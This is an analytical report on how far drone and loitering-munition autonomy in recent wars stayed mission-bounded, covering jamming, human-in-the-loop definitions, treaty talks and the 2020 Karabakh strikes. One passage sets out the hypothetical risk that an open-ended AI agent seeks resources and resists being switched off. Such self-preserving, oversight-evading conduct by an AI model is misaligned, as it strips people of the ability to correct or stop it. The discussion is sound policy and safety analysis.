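# Whether battlefield autonomy in recent wars has stayed mission-bounded

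## How drones are steered and what jamming does to them

Battlefield autonomy means that software, usually on board the weapon, does some of the flying, searching or aiming that a soldier would otherwise do. In the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh, Gaza and Ukraine, armies handed over this work because of jamming, which is radio interference that cuts a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation, and because combat moved too fast for the people available to keep up. How far the handover went is disputed. Autonomy is mission-bounded if it is limited in advance to a set place, time and kind of target, and ends with the mission. In open-ended target pursuit, the machine searches for and attacks targets without such tight limits. Many of these weapons are drones, and knowing how people steer them helps in judging what a drone did alone.

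### Three kinds of drone

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, whose pilot wears goggles and steers by live video from its camera. Most carry an explosive and crash into the target. Russian and Ukrainian forces began using them in late 2022, and by 2023 both armies depended on them, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, puts Ukraine's monthly use at about 10,000 drones in 2024 and more than 200,000 in 2025. Her study, written for the Australian Army's research centre, draws on interviews with 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials and engineers.

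A loitering munition is a flying weapon that can circle an area while an operator or its own software looks for a target, then dives at the target and explodes. Russia's Lancet is the best-known example from the war in Ukraine. Molloy describes it being paired with a reconnaissance drone, which watches for a Ukrainian gun to fire and then stays overhead to see whether the Lancet hits the gun.

One-way long-range drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, are in effect cheap cruise missiles that fly hundreds of kilometres to power stations, air bases or refineries. The types of drone overlap (Molloy also calls FPV drones "miniature loitering munitions"), so a weapon's label is a poor guide to how much it does by itself.

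### What jamming breaks

A pilot sends commands to the drone over a radio channel called the control link and receives the camera picture over a video link. The drone may also need a position fix, normally from a satellite system such as GPS. An FPV pilot can navigate by looking at the ground and may never need the satellites. A long-range drone on a preset route can fly for hours with no pilot, but without a position fix it gets lost. Loitering munitions often use all three.

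In the crudest form of jamming, a transmitter broadcasts noise on the frequencies the drone uses, strongly enough that the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. If the control link is lost, the drone stops responding, and what it does next depends on its programming. If the video link is lost, the drone may still respond, but the pilot can't see where it is going. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, regards video as the weaker point for both armies, because nearly all FPV pilots steer by it. He also found Russian noise jamming far more effective than Russian attempts to send false commands over the control link, and judged that interference with control links had not put Ukraine's fleet of small drones out of action.

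Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served for six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, had a worse opinion of the drones. Trench Art (2025), a military newsletter, quotes him calling them "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming". The two accounts are compatible, because an army that uses 200,000 drones a month can lose many flights to jamming and still have a working fleet, though individual pilots will mostly remember the failures.

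Satellite navigation can be disrupted in two ways. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, which is possible because they are very faint by the time they reach the ground, and leaves the receiver unable to calculate a position. Spoofing uses counterfeit satellite signals to make the receiver calculate the wrong position. It is harder to notice because the coordinates still look plausible while the drone flies off course. The usual fallback is inertial navigation, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers track every turn and change of speed from a known starting point. It uses no outside signal, so it cannot be jammed, but Military Machine notes that its error grows with flight time until the weapon can miss something the size of a building.

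Links also fail without jamming. The radios on small drones work best with a clear line between the two antennas. A drone flying high has that line, but when it descends to hit a truck or a trench, a ridge, a row of trees or a building can block it. Molloy reports that radio-controlled FPV drones lose their signal as soon as they enter a building or a tunnel. Any jammer protecting the target makes the problem worse, because the drone ends its flight close to the jammer and far from its pilot. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video in the final seconds, when small corrections determine whether the drone hits, and a moving truck will no longer be where the pilot last saw it.

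One remedy for jamming is to steer the drone through a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind it, instead of by radio. Another is to let the drone finish its attack without a link. The American Switchblade loitering munition has an autopilot that takes over for the final run. The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability appears to be making its way* explains that this helps where terrain may block the line of sight. Ukrainian FPV drones now have similar software, known as target lock, which keeps the drone flying at an object the pilot has picked. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* suggests that target lock may be a cheaper answer to jamming than the cable.

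### The jobs a machine can take over

The word "autonomous" covers several jobs, and most of the confusion about autonomous weapons comes from treating those jobs as one. For example, an army might send a drone against trucks on a road.

- **Holding a course** means getting the drone to the road despite wind and lost signals. A person has already decided where it goes.
- **Finding objects** means marking the things in the camera image that look like trucks. Engineers call the software automatic target recognition.
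- **Choosing one** means settling which of the marked trucks to attack, or whether to attack any of them.
- **Steering into it** means keeping the drone pointed at that truck until impact.

A machine can do any of these while a person does the rest. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the usual arrangement in Ukraine up to early 2025. Software navigated, recognized vehicles or handled the final approach, but a single system seldom found, selected and attacked a target by itself, and people still decided whether to attack. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

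Ukraine's Defense Ministry has described a fuller handover for drones that strike well behind the front. An operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map, according to the ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The onboard computer then takes over navigation and targeting, recognizes military equipment, puts a tracking marker on it and guides the dive. The account comes from a belligerent describing its own weapons, and it doesn't make clear whether anyone confirms the marked target before the dive. If nobody confirms it, the computer does all four jobs, but only inside a square that a person picked.

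In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, one expert says that a human operator can decide which vehicle is worth following, whereas the software heads for whatever best matches the images in its memory. "Choosing" therefore overstates what the software does, since it doesn't assess whether a truck is worth attacking or who might be standing beside it.

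### Finding a position by comparing pictures

Holding a course is the job that jamming of satellite navigation attacks most directly, and the main substitute is image-matching navigation. It works in a cycle:

1. Before launch, the crew loads stored pictures of the ground along the route, typically satellite images.
2. In flight, the drone keeps a running estimate of its position from its inertial sensors. The estimate drifts.
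3. A camera photographs the ground below. The computer compares the photograph with the stored pictures near the estimated position, searching for the spot where roads, rivers and the shape of the land line up.
4. The distance between the estimated spot and the matching spot is the accumulated error. The autopilot corrects for it, turns back toward the route, and the cycle begins again.

The method needs no outside signal, but the camera must be able to see the ground, and the ground must have enough features to match. Trench Art (2026) reported that Ukraine's special operations forces use it as a backup on larger one-way drones when weather, terrain or jamming cuts the connection to the operator. Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range drones and missiles, told UNN that it compares the camera view with a map to make the last correction before the target.

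The principle behind this is decades old. The American Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1980s measured the height of the ground beneath it with a radar altimeter and compared the profile with a stored elevation map. Versions with conventional warheads also carried a camera and matched its pictures against stored scenes near the target. Cameras and computers are now cheap enough to put on a weapon that an army can afford to lose every day.

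Image matching determines the drone's position but plays no part in choosing what to hit. A drone that uses it to reach a fuel depot chosen by planners has as narrow a mission as a Tomahawk did. However, a drone with an onboard camera and computer already has much of the hardware it would need to look for vehicles as well.

### The pace of combat

Jamming gives armies a reason to automate navigation and the final approach, and a shortage of soldiers gives them a reason to automate more. Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials told CSIS that a central aim was to take their own soldiers out of direct combat. The soldiers who remain get tired, work under stress and need training. CSIS reports that automated functions shorten this training, with people learning to operate drones that have them in half an hour to a day, whereas manual flying took many hours of practice.

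Drones also produce a large volume of material that people have to review. They supply 86 percent of the targeting data that reaches Ukrainian commanders, according to the estimate in Molloy, and practically every combat unit receives live video. CSIS lists the limited human capacity to combine so many streams among the main reasons for automation, and says software already replaces 99 percent of the human labor in sound and text analysis for intelligence. That figure concerns sorting information and has no direct bearing on attacks, but it indicates that the bottleneck is the human capacity to process information.

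Armies also have very little time to find an enemy gun, decide and strike, because gunners now fire and move off at once. Molloy explains why they do this with an incident near Avdiivka in June 2023. A Russian missile missed a Ukrainian rocket launcher that had just fired, and a Lancet followed. The crew abandoned the vehicle, and the Lancet narrowly missed it.

These pressures are reasons to automate different tasks. If the link breaks, a machine that can finish the attack a pilot began is enough. Such a machine does little for an army that is short of pilots, because every strike still takes up one person's attention. For the same number of people to carry out more strikes, the machine has to find some of the targets and perhaps choose some of them, and the limits on a mission start to matter at that point. American planners also argue from speed. In a revised targeting doctrine of April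 2026, which the Pentagon has not released publicly but Bloomberg has reviewed, they write that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has approved the target. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it after launch. The US doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains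 in the loop for critical operational decisions. Fire Point's chief executive, Irina Terekh, told UNN that her company uses both arrangements and that a human should make the final decision, though this is a manufacturer's description of its own product.

A supervisor on the loop can stop a weapon only while the communications link works, so jamming can turn an on-the-loop weapon into an out-of-the-loop one in mid-flight. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons addressed a similar risk. It required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost communications, would not attack anything an authorized operator had not already selected.

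The Pentagon issued that directive, number 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon the most commonly cited, while noting that no universal one exists. Under the revised text, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that "human" had been removed, but the change has little effect because the directive defines an operator as a person.

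Under the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates this category with having a human in the loop. Weapons with a human on the loop count as autonomous, because the definition expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. Contrary to a widespread belief, US policy neither forbids autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but there is no agreed way to measure them.

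This wording may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to issue an update. None had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report. Ukraine had no legal definition at the time of CSIS's study, and Ukrainian sources often call any unmanned vehicle "autonomous", so in a Ukrainian press release the word may mean only that the vehicle had no one aboard.

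The American test depends on who selects the target. A drone that uses image matching to fly 500 kilometres and strike a refinery chosen in advance is not an autonomous weapon under this test, but one that flies a few hundred metres and picks out a truck by itself is. A weapon with target lock counts as semi-autonomous if the pilot chose the object. The definition sets no limit on place, duration or number of targets. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, arguably meets it, as Just Security observes, even though it attacks only radars that are transmitting.

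## How to tell a bounded mission from an open-ended one

The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on who selects the target, so it covers both a gun that guards one gate and a drone that searches a whole province for targets. International law doesn't yet make a finer distinction. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they gave a group of experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Judging the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh, Gaza and Ukraine therefore requires a separate test that covers the mission as well as the machine.

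### Seven dimensions

| Dimension | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | None, because the drone flies at one chosen vehicle | A whole district, or as far as the battery lasts |
| Time allowed | The seconds between target lock and impact | Hours of circling, or no expiry at all |
| Target class | One distinctive military object, such as a transmitting radar | Any vehicle, or any person |
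| Who picks the object and the aim point | A person picks both | The software picks both |
| Switching targets | If the target disappears, the attack ends | The weapon moves on to the next candidate |
| Number of attacks | One | As many as ammunition and power allow |
| Recall | A person can call off the attack until the last moment | Nobody can stop it after launch |

The search area and the time allowed both affect how much the person launching a weapon can foresee. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where. A crew that has just watched a field through a reconnaissance drone has a good idea of what a weapon will encounter there in the next minute, but knows much less about what will be there three hours later, when a farmer or an ambulance may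 have driven in.

The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone used against Russian oil refineries, shows how narrowly a mission can be defined. One of its operators told CSIS that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the target and lays out the mission minute by minute. People choose the target before takeoff, even though it may be more than 1,250 km away.

Much of the legal argument concerns the target class. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants that ban, as well as a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrictions on the rest. There is also a technical reason to treat people separately. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that machines generally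 identify vehicles and other platforms more reliably than they can judge whether a person is a combatant.

Software may be able to recognize more types of object than it has been ordered to attack. ZIR, a Ukrainian autonomy kit that CSIS examined, recognizes civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. A crew could restrict such a kit to tanks or let it attack anything on the list, so the list alone doesn't show how broad the mission was.

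The object and the aim point should be considered separately because a person may choose one and leave the other to the machine. Ukrainian drone operators told CSIS that their guidance software would probably hit a chosen tank, though not necessarily at its weakest point. In that case, the software affects only where on the tank the drone hits, within a metre or two. If a person chooses only a street and the software chooses which car to hit, the software's choice of aim point determines who dies.

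Switching targets and attacking repeatedly increase the harm a mistake can do. A one-way drone that mistakes a tractor for a target destroys one tractor, but a drone that returns for more bombs can repeat the error all day. Operators can limit the damage by recalling the drone, but only while the radio link works. A timer that disarms the weapon after ten minutes is a cruder limit, but it works even when the link is jammed.

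A working link also lets people loosen the limits. Lundgren and Wood give the example of missile-armed drones sent only to observe, which their supervisors switch to attack mode when the drones find enemy positions. A mission can start narrow and widen in flight, so the launch order may not describe the attack that followed.

Some rows of the table will stay blank for many attacks. Anews notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved. Video of a drone hitting a truck may show the object and the moment of impact, but it rarely shows what the crew entered before launch or what the drone would have done if the truck had escaped. A blank row is not evidence that the setting was either wide or narrow.

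### Working out a search area

If a drone's camera points straight down and the drone never searches the same ground twice, the area it searches is its speed multiplied by its flying time and the width of the strip the camera sees. A drone flying at 100 km/h for 30 minutes covers 50 km, so with a strip 500 m wide it searches 50 km × 0.5 km, or 25 square km. Doubling either the flying time or the strip width would increase the area to 50 square km.

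That figure is an upper limit, since turns overlap and trees hide part of the ground. It also differs from the area the crew allows the drone to search. If the crew confines the same drone to a 2 km by 2 km square, it can sweep those 4 square km in just under five minutes, or about six times in half an hour. The search area stays small, but each pass gives the software another chance to find something, including vehicles that arrived after the crew set the limits.

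A drone locked on a chosen vehicle does not search any area, though it may still fly some distance without a pilot. CSIS reports that target recognition in combat worked from about 1 km away on average, a distance a drone covers in 36 seconds at 100 km/h. The Lyutyi's 1,250 km flight also involves no search, but a drone looking for vehicles along the same route, in a strip of the same 500 m width, would search 625 square km.

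Several drones launched together have to count as one mission. If ten of them search separate ground for half an hour each, they can cover up to 250 square km and make ten attacks, even though each drone looks modest on its own. The calculation also has to include who and what is in the area, because searching 25 square km of empty steppe is far less risky than searching 25 square km of suburb.

### Human control is a separate question

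Whether a person is at the controls does not determine whether a weapon is bounded or open-ended, as an automatic sentry gun shows. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, describes a gun that fires at any moving object within a set location. A commander can switch it on and off, but the entry still classes it as out of the loop because, once activated, it selects and engages targets on its own. The gun can fire only within that location, but its target class there is very wide, since "any moving object" includes a child or a dog.

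A mission can also be open-ended when a person controls the weapon throughout. A pilot can steer an FPV drone along a road through a fiber-optic cable, with no particular target in mind, and attack whatever turns up. The pilot picks every object and aim point and can turn back at any moment, but the mission is still open-ended if nobody has limited the place, the time or the kind of target.

Drawing on Australian military doctrine, Hepworth and colleagues explain that command covers leadership and decisions, while control concerns how orders are carried out. Under the approach that many Western armies call mission command, a commander states an operation's purpose and limits, then lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. A mission's narrowness comes mainly from command, because someone sets the limits beforehand, whereas having a human in the loop is a form of control.

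Hepworth and colleagues want to apply the command model to robots because they think the phrase "meaningful human control" implies that people will manage machines too closely. The approach is weak because limits set in advance depend on a forecast of what the robot will encounter. A trusted lieutenant who finds a school where the map shows a barracks can reconsider the order, but software trained to recognize trucks will keep searching for trucks.

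Diplomats have been arguing over much the same point. Their expert group has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), permits the use of these weapons only in accordance with the law of war. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a Reaching Critical Will bulletin that follows the talks, lists among its questions whether people may exercise their judgement indirectly, before the system selects a target. Turkey later told the group that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript. If judgement before launch is enough, protecting civilians depends mostly on the limits on area, time and target class.

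### Wider search and open-ended optimization

The distinction also matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. One argument is that rivalry between states creates demand for AI agents with open-ended aims. An agent ordered to guard a bridge until dawn needs new orders at dawn, while one ordered to keep its country's forces ahead of the enemy's never finishes, so people don't have to spend time writing its next task. If one state gains an advantage this way, its rival has a reason to do the same, even if both would prefer agents with short, limited tasks. The danger is that a sufficiently capable agent might seek more resources and try to avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any open-ended aim.

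Recent wars can test part of this argument, that pressure from an enemy leads armies to loosen the limits on their machines. CSIS lists competitive pressure from the adversary among the forces that shaped Ukraine's development of autonomy. But armies also have reasons to keep the limits tight, since a commander who can't predict where a weapon will strike may lose his own soldiers to it. CSIS warns that the opacity of modern AI makes its results in combat unpredictable.

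The wars offer much less evidence about open-ended optimization, in which a system makes its own plans toward a broad goal and gathers the means to achieve it, which might include equipment, computing power or access to networks. A wider search for targets is different. A drone that searches 25 square km for trucks runs the same recognition software over each camera image. The limits on its search area, target class and flying time may be dangerously loose, but it doesn't work out that bombing a fuel depot would stop more trucks, or try to obtain a second drone.

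Some military projects are moving toward machines that plan. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "full mission autonomy" for a system that receives a broad goal, then plans and carries out its own attack. The paper places much of this work in air combat, where developers want uncrewed aircraft to fly under the command of human pilots. The German company Helsing has tested software that took full control of a Gripen fighter, with a human supervisor on board, against a piloted one. Such software plans toward a goal, but that goal is still a single engagement using equipment that people have supplied, which is well short of open-ended optimization.

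Planning and wide search can also occur separately. A system told to destroy one bridge has a single target and no search area, but it could make elaborate plans and seize whatever it needed to carry them out. That mission would count as narrow on the seven dimensions, because they measure how far a weapon may look for targets. A claim about optimization needs different evidence, such as the system setting its own intermediate goals.

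### Checking the dimensions against definitions

Recent work on defining autonomous weapons gives a way to check whether the seven dimensions leave anything out. Lundgren and Wood argue that common definitions like the American one are too broad, since they cover landmines and missile interceptors and might cover a chatbot that chooses people online and sends them propaganda. They also criticize the more demanding definitions, also common, for leaving out weapons that most people would count as autonomous. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for instance, used to require that an autonomous system understand "higher-level intent and direction", which made it easy to say that Britain had no such weapons.

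One basic definition covers any machine-based weapon that, if it works properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. Optional terms can be added to specify how autonomous the weapon is, which functions are autonomous, whether it attacks people or objects, and other features such as swarming.

Target class appears in both the additions and the dimensions, and the added list of autonomous functions corresponds roughly to the question of who picks the object. Lundgren and Wood say that a machine tracking a target that a person has already identified is "much less fraught" than one finding the target. That supports placing target lock near the narrow end.

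Their list, which they describe as incomplete, has no term for search area, time limit, number of attacks or recall. The omission makes sense because they want to classify weapons by design, and they object to definitions under which a drone stops being an autonomous weapon whenever it flies a reconnaissance mission. These dimensions change with the mission, so the same drone can be bounded on one mission and open-ended on the next. Criteria that vary this way would be a flaw in a legal definition of a weapon, but they are necessary for judging what armies did with one. Wood and colleagues themselves say that context and limits on use usually matter more than the system in deciding whether its use is permissible.

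A landmine counts as an autonomous weapon under the broad definition. It is extremely narrow in that it never moves and can attack only once. But it may remain active for decades, it goes off under anyone heavy enough, and nobody can recall it. Adding up the rows into one score would give the landmine a middling result and miss what makes it dangerous, so each case needs a judgement on every row.

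Lundgren and Wood also discuss learning during use, which the table omits. If a weapon can alter its own program in the field, a target class fixed before launch may no longer hold when the weapon attacks. They think such a weapon would almost certainly be illegal because nobody could test it adequately. Any evidence of such learning in a real case would make every limit in the table less reliable.

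The choice of verbs also matters. In 2026 the chair of the UN expert group restored "identify" beside "select and engage" in the draft description of lethal autonomous weapons, despite concerns that the extra verb would narrow it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Lundgren and Wood report that the description the group later agreed on includes all three verbs. A manufacturer might therefore argue that a weapon falls outside the description if a person identified a column of vehicles and the software only chose one of them. The dimensions avoid this problem by recording that the person chose the column and the machine chose the vehicle.

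### Competing readings of the evidence

One reading is that battlefield autonomy is chiefly a fallback for lost links. Wood and colleagues support this reading in their discussion of "last mile" autonomy, which they divide into two kinds. Some weapons make the final selection of a target within specific limits people have already set. Others take over only if interference cuts the connection, so that the mission can still succeed. They stress that weapons of the first kind are "not covering vast unbounded areas searching for targets".

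This describes what such systems are for and fits the problem that jamming creates, but it is weaker evidence of how armies use them. The paper sorts types of military AI and, by its own account, mostly sets aside how particular systems are deployed. Its Ukrainian example relies partly on a manufacturer's description. Confirming that autonomy is a fallback for a lost link would require evidence from combat that the software takes over only after a person has chosen the target, and ends the attack if it loses that target. Evidence that crews with a reliable link, such as a cable, make little use of machine targeting would also support this reading. Weapons that routinely search for their own targets while the link is working would be strong evidence against it.

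CSIS goes further and concludes that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. That conclusion depends on a demanding definition, which requires a system to accomplish goals independently or with minimal supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. CSIS found that the main obstacle was AI, which was not yet good enough to merge the separate functions into one autonomous process. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated the machines remotely. AI use was also small in scale. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 equaled about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

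A weapon could choose its own targets and still not count as autonomous under CSIS's test. CSIS reports that ZIR's software could carry out, without communications, a mission to locate and destroy targets within a specified zone. If no person approves the target, the weapon meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon, even though its mission is confined to that zone. CSIS also uses "human in the loop" for arrangements in which operators can override the machine, which is closer to "human on the loop". Its finding that people kept the decision to attack is therefore a little less firm than it sounds.

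CSIS's conclusion is also dated, because its interviews predate the cases of 2026 and the latest events CSIS describes are from 2024. Extending the conclusion to the present would require evidence that people still approve individual attacks and that new systems still depend on people when conditions change unexpectedly. Under CSIS's demanding definition of autonomy, one drone that chose which truck to attack wouldn't refute the conclusion, but it would show that a machine can choose what to destroy and still count as "not yet autonomous."

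Others see machines steadily taking over more of the choices. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn says that autonomous weapons are no longer hypothetical and that reports of their testing, integration and deployment are growing. She was campaigning for a treaty, and she doesn't distinguish tests from attacks in her statement.

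CSIS provides more specific material for this reading in the plans of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for drones. Its road map to full autonomy has five steps:

1. Software steers the drone into a target that the pilot has chosen. The company was already producing this module in series.
2. The drone drops a bomb by itself, after which the pilot flies it home.
3. Neural networks identify and track targets automatically.
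4. The drone navigates without GPS, using cameras, other sensors and stored maps.
5. Takeoff and landing become automatic, which would also allow sentry drones to launch themselves at incoming FPV drones.

CSIS considers this typical of Ukrainian companies. It is strong evidence of the companies' aims, but most of the steps automate flying. Bombing and returning lets one drone make more attacks. Automatic targeting is the step that could let the drone choose its target, but even that wouldn't determine how large an area it may search. The sentry drones would choose targets without a person, but only from enemy drones near a particular trench. Drones can therefore be given more choice over targets without being sent on open-ended pursuits.

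Confirming the drift would require a series of weapons used in combat whose settings widen over time in the same rows of the table. The evidence would be stronger if armies kept the wider settings when jamming no longer required them. A Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia and a Ukrainian trial known as "Terminator" are relevant to whether machines have begun to choose their targets, but neither a single strike nor a trial can establish a trend.

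## Loitering munitions in Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya, 2020

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought for 44 days in the autumn of 2020 over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenians had controlled since 1994. Azerbaijan won, and its drones did so much of the damage that European Security & Defence (2021) calls the war the first modern one decided mainly by unmanned weapons. These weapons had nobody on board, but people appear to have picked most of the targets through a camera. A UN panel made a stronger claim of autonomy about Libya that same year, describing drones that could attack without any link to an operator.

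### What Azerbaijan flew

The Bayraktar TB2 is a Turkish aircraft with a 12-metre wingspan that a crew on the ground flies by remote control. It drops small guided bombs and returns to base to rearm. Azerbaijan acquired it only months before the war, perhaps as late as June 2020, according to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*.

Azerbaijan had already bought three types of Israeli loitering munition, the Harop, the Orbiter and the SkyStriker. Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), who catalogue military equipment, give the Harop a 23 kg warhead, against 5 or 10 kg for the SkyStriker and 3 kg for the Orbiter. CSIS doesn't describe how the SkyStriker and Orbiter found their targets. Azerbaijan also reportedly fitted old Soviet An-2 biplanes with remote controls and used them as decoys.

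### The Harop and the Harpy

A Harop can circle for about six hours while its camera sends pictures to an operator, who picks a fixed or moving target for it to dive on. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, developed it from the Harpy, a 1980s design that finds targets without an operator. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for law students, reprints an article from The Verge that explains how the Harpy works. A crew fires it from the ground into a target area, where it can stay for up to nine hours. It scans for the radar emissions of air defenses and dives on any it finds. Soldiers often switch their radars off to hide them, but the Harpy can fly for so long that it may still be overhead when they switch them on again.

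The Harpy therefore combines a wide search area and a long time limit with a very narrow target class. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. The Harpy is much less likely to mistake a person for a target than a weapon that relies on a camera. But a radar signal carries no information about who is near the antenna, so the narrow target class doesn't protect people next to a genuine target.

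Accounts conflict on how the Harop finds its targets. Asia Times calls it an anti-radiation drone, meaning one that attacks radars, and writes that it can home in on emissions autonomously. It may well be able to work both this way and under an operator's control, and the targets offer some evidence of which way Azerbaijan used it. *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Rubin 2020) describes videos of Harops hitting tanks and trucks, some of them moving fast. A video in The War Zone's *the sound of this nighttime suicide drone strike is absolutely terrifying* purports to show a Harop hitting an Armenian outpost. Radar homing can't explain those strikes, because ordinary trucks and outposts don't emit radar signals, but an operator using a camera could have guided them.

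The videos of strikes on radars are more ambiguous. Rubin notes that the antennas of Armenian S-300 long-range anti-aircraft systems were still turning a split second before impact. A weapon that homes on radar emissions could have found a transmitting radar by itself, but an operator watching the video could also have chosen the target.

There is no good evidence that Azerbaijan used the Harpy itself. CSIS does not name it among the country's purchases, and it is missing from the inventory that Mitzer and Oliemans compiled in December 2021. That inventory includes one loitering munition they couldn't identify, so it does not fully rule out the Harpy. Asia Times points out that some people call the Harop the "Harpy 2", which makes the two easy to confuse.

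### Strikes on Armenian air defenses

According to Rubin, the founding director of Israel's missile defense agency, Azerbaijan sent the unmanned biplanes over the battlefield, and some Armenian batteries gave away their positions by locking their radars onto them. Azerbaijani forces then marked those batteries for destruction by a TB2 or a Harop. On this account, the decoys had already exposed the target, so the weapon that followed did not need to search for one by itself.

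Mitzer made the most careful count of losses, using video clips that both sides released. Rubin cites his tally of 26 Armenian air defense systems, 14 radars, 185 tanks and 451 trucks. Armenia had an estimated 40 mobile air defense systems before the war, so it lost roughly two-thirds of them.

Counts of S-300 losses are less certain. Rubin writes that Harops destroyed at least two S-300 batteries inside Armenia. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, claimed that his forces had destroyed seven launchers, two guidance stations and one radar. The two counts can't be compared directly because a battery consists of several vehicles. CSIS also cautions that Aliyev's numbers may be exaggerated or that some of the equipment may have survived. Asia Times reported that Armenia denied an earlier Azerbaijani claim to have destroyed an S-300 with a Harop.

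Much of the visual evidence came from one side. RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* notes that Azerbaijan's defense ministry was publishing strike videos on social media. The ministry had an incentive to publish hits and leave out misses, so the videos are better evidence of what the weapons could do than of how often they failed.

The totals also don't separate losses caused by the Harop from those caused by the TB2. The TB2 found targets for other weapons and bombed some itself. CSIS attributes its success partly to Armenia's obsolete air defenses, many of which couldn't reach the altitude at which it flew. A crew was flying the TB2, so its share of the losses, however large, isn't evidence about autonomy.

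Once the air defenses were gone, Azerbaijan's drones attacked tanks, artillery and supply trucks, and later troop concentrations and fortified positions, all within six weeks. The Harop's targets had not been limited to air defenses before the war either. In April 2016, what appeared to be a Harop struck a bus full of Armenian volunteers and killed seven, according to an Armenian defense ministry spokesman cited in iHLS's *IAI’s Harop Kamikazes Near Azerbaijan Conflict*.

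### Did jamming change how the weapons were controlled?

Rubin suspects that Azerbaijan may have jammed Armenian radars. The TB2 is large enough that radar crews should have seen it long before it was close enough to drop its bombs, yet some videos show radars turning with no sign that they had detected anything. He has a simpler explanation for the much smaller Harop: the S-300's old radar may not have been able to detect it. Even if he is right about the TB2, jamming a radar protects a drone from being shot down but doesn't affect its link to the pilot, so it gives no reason to have software do the pilot's work.

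Jamming of Azerbaijan's drones would have given their crews a reason to switch to automatic targeting. CSIS reports that a Russian-supplied electronic warfare system, the Polye-21, disrupted Azerbaijani drone operations, but only for four days. CSIS doesn't explain what the system interfered with or how the crews coped, and it doesn't mention any such switch.

Disruption lasted only four days of the 44-day war, and Azerbaijan could keep using weapons that depended on a link because it mostly held. The war is therefore a weak test of the idea that jamming pushes armies toward autonomy. It is more useful as a baseline for what remotely controlled drones could achieve when the enemy did little to jam them.

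### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

In Libya, the UN-backed Government of National Accord was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who had attacked the capital, Tripoli, in 2019. Turkey sent the government weapons and military advisers. The government announced an offensive on 27 March 2020 and had pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June.

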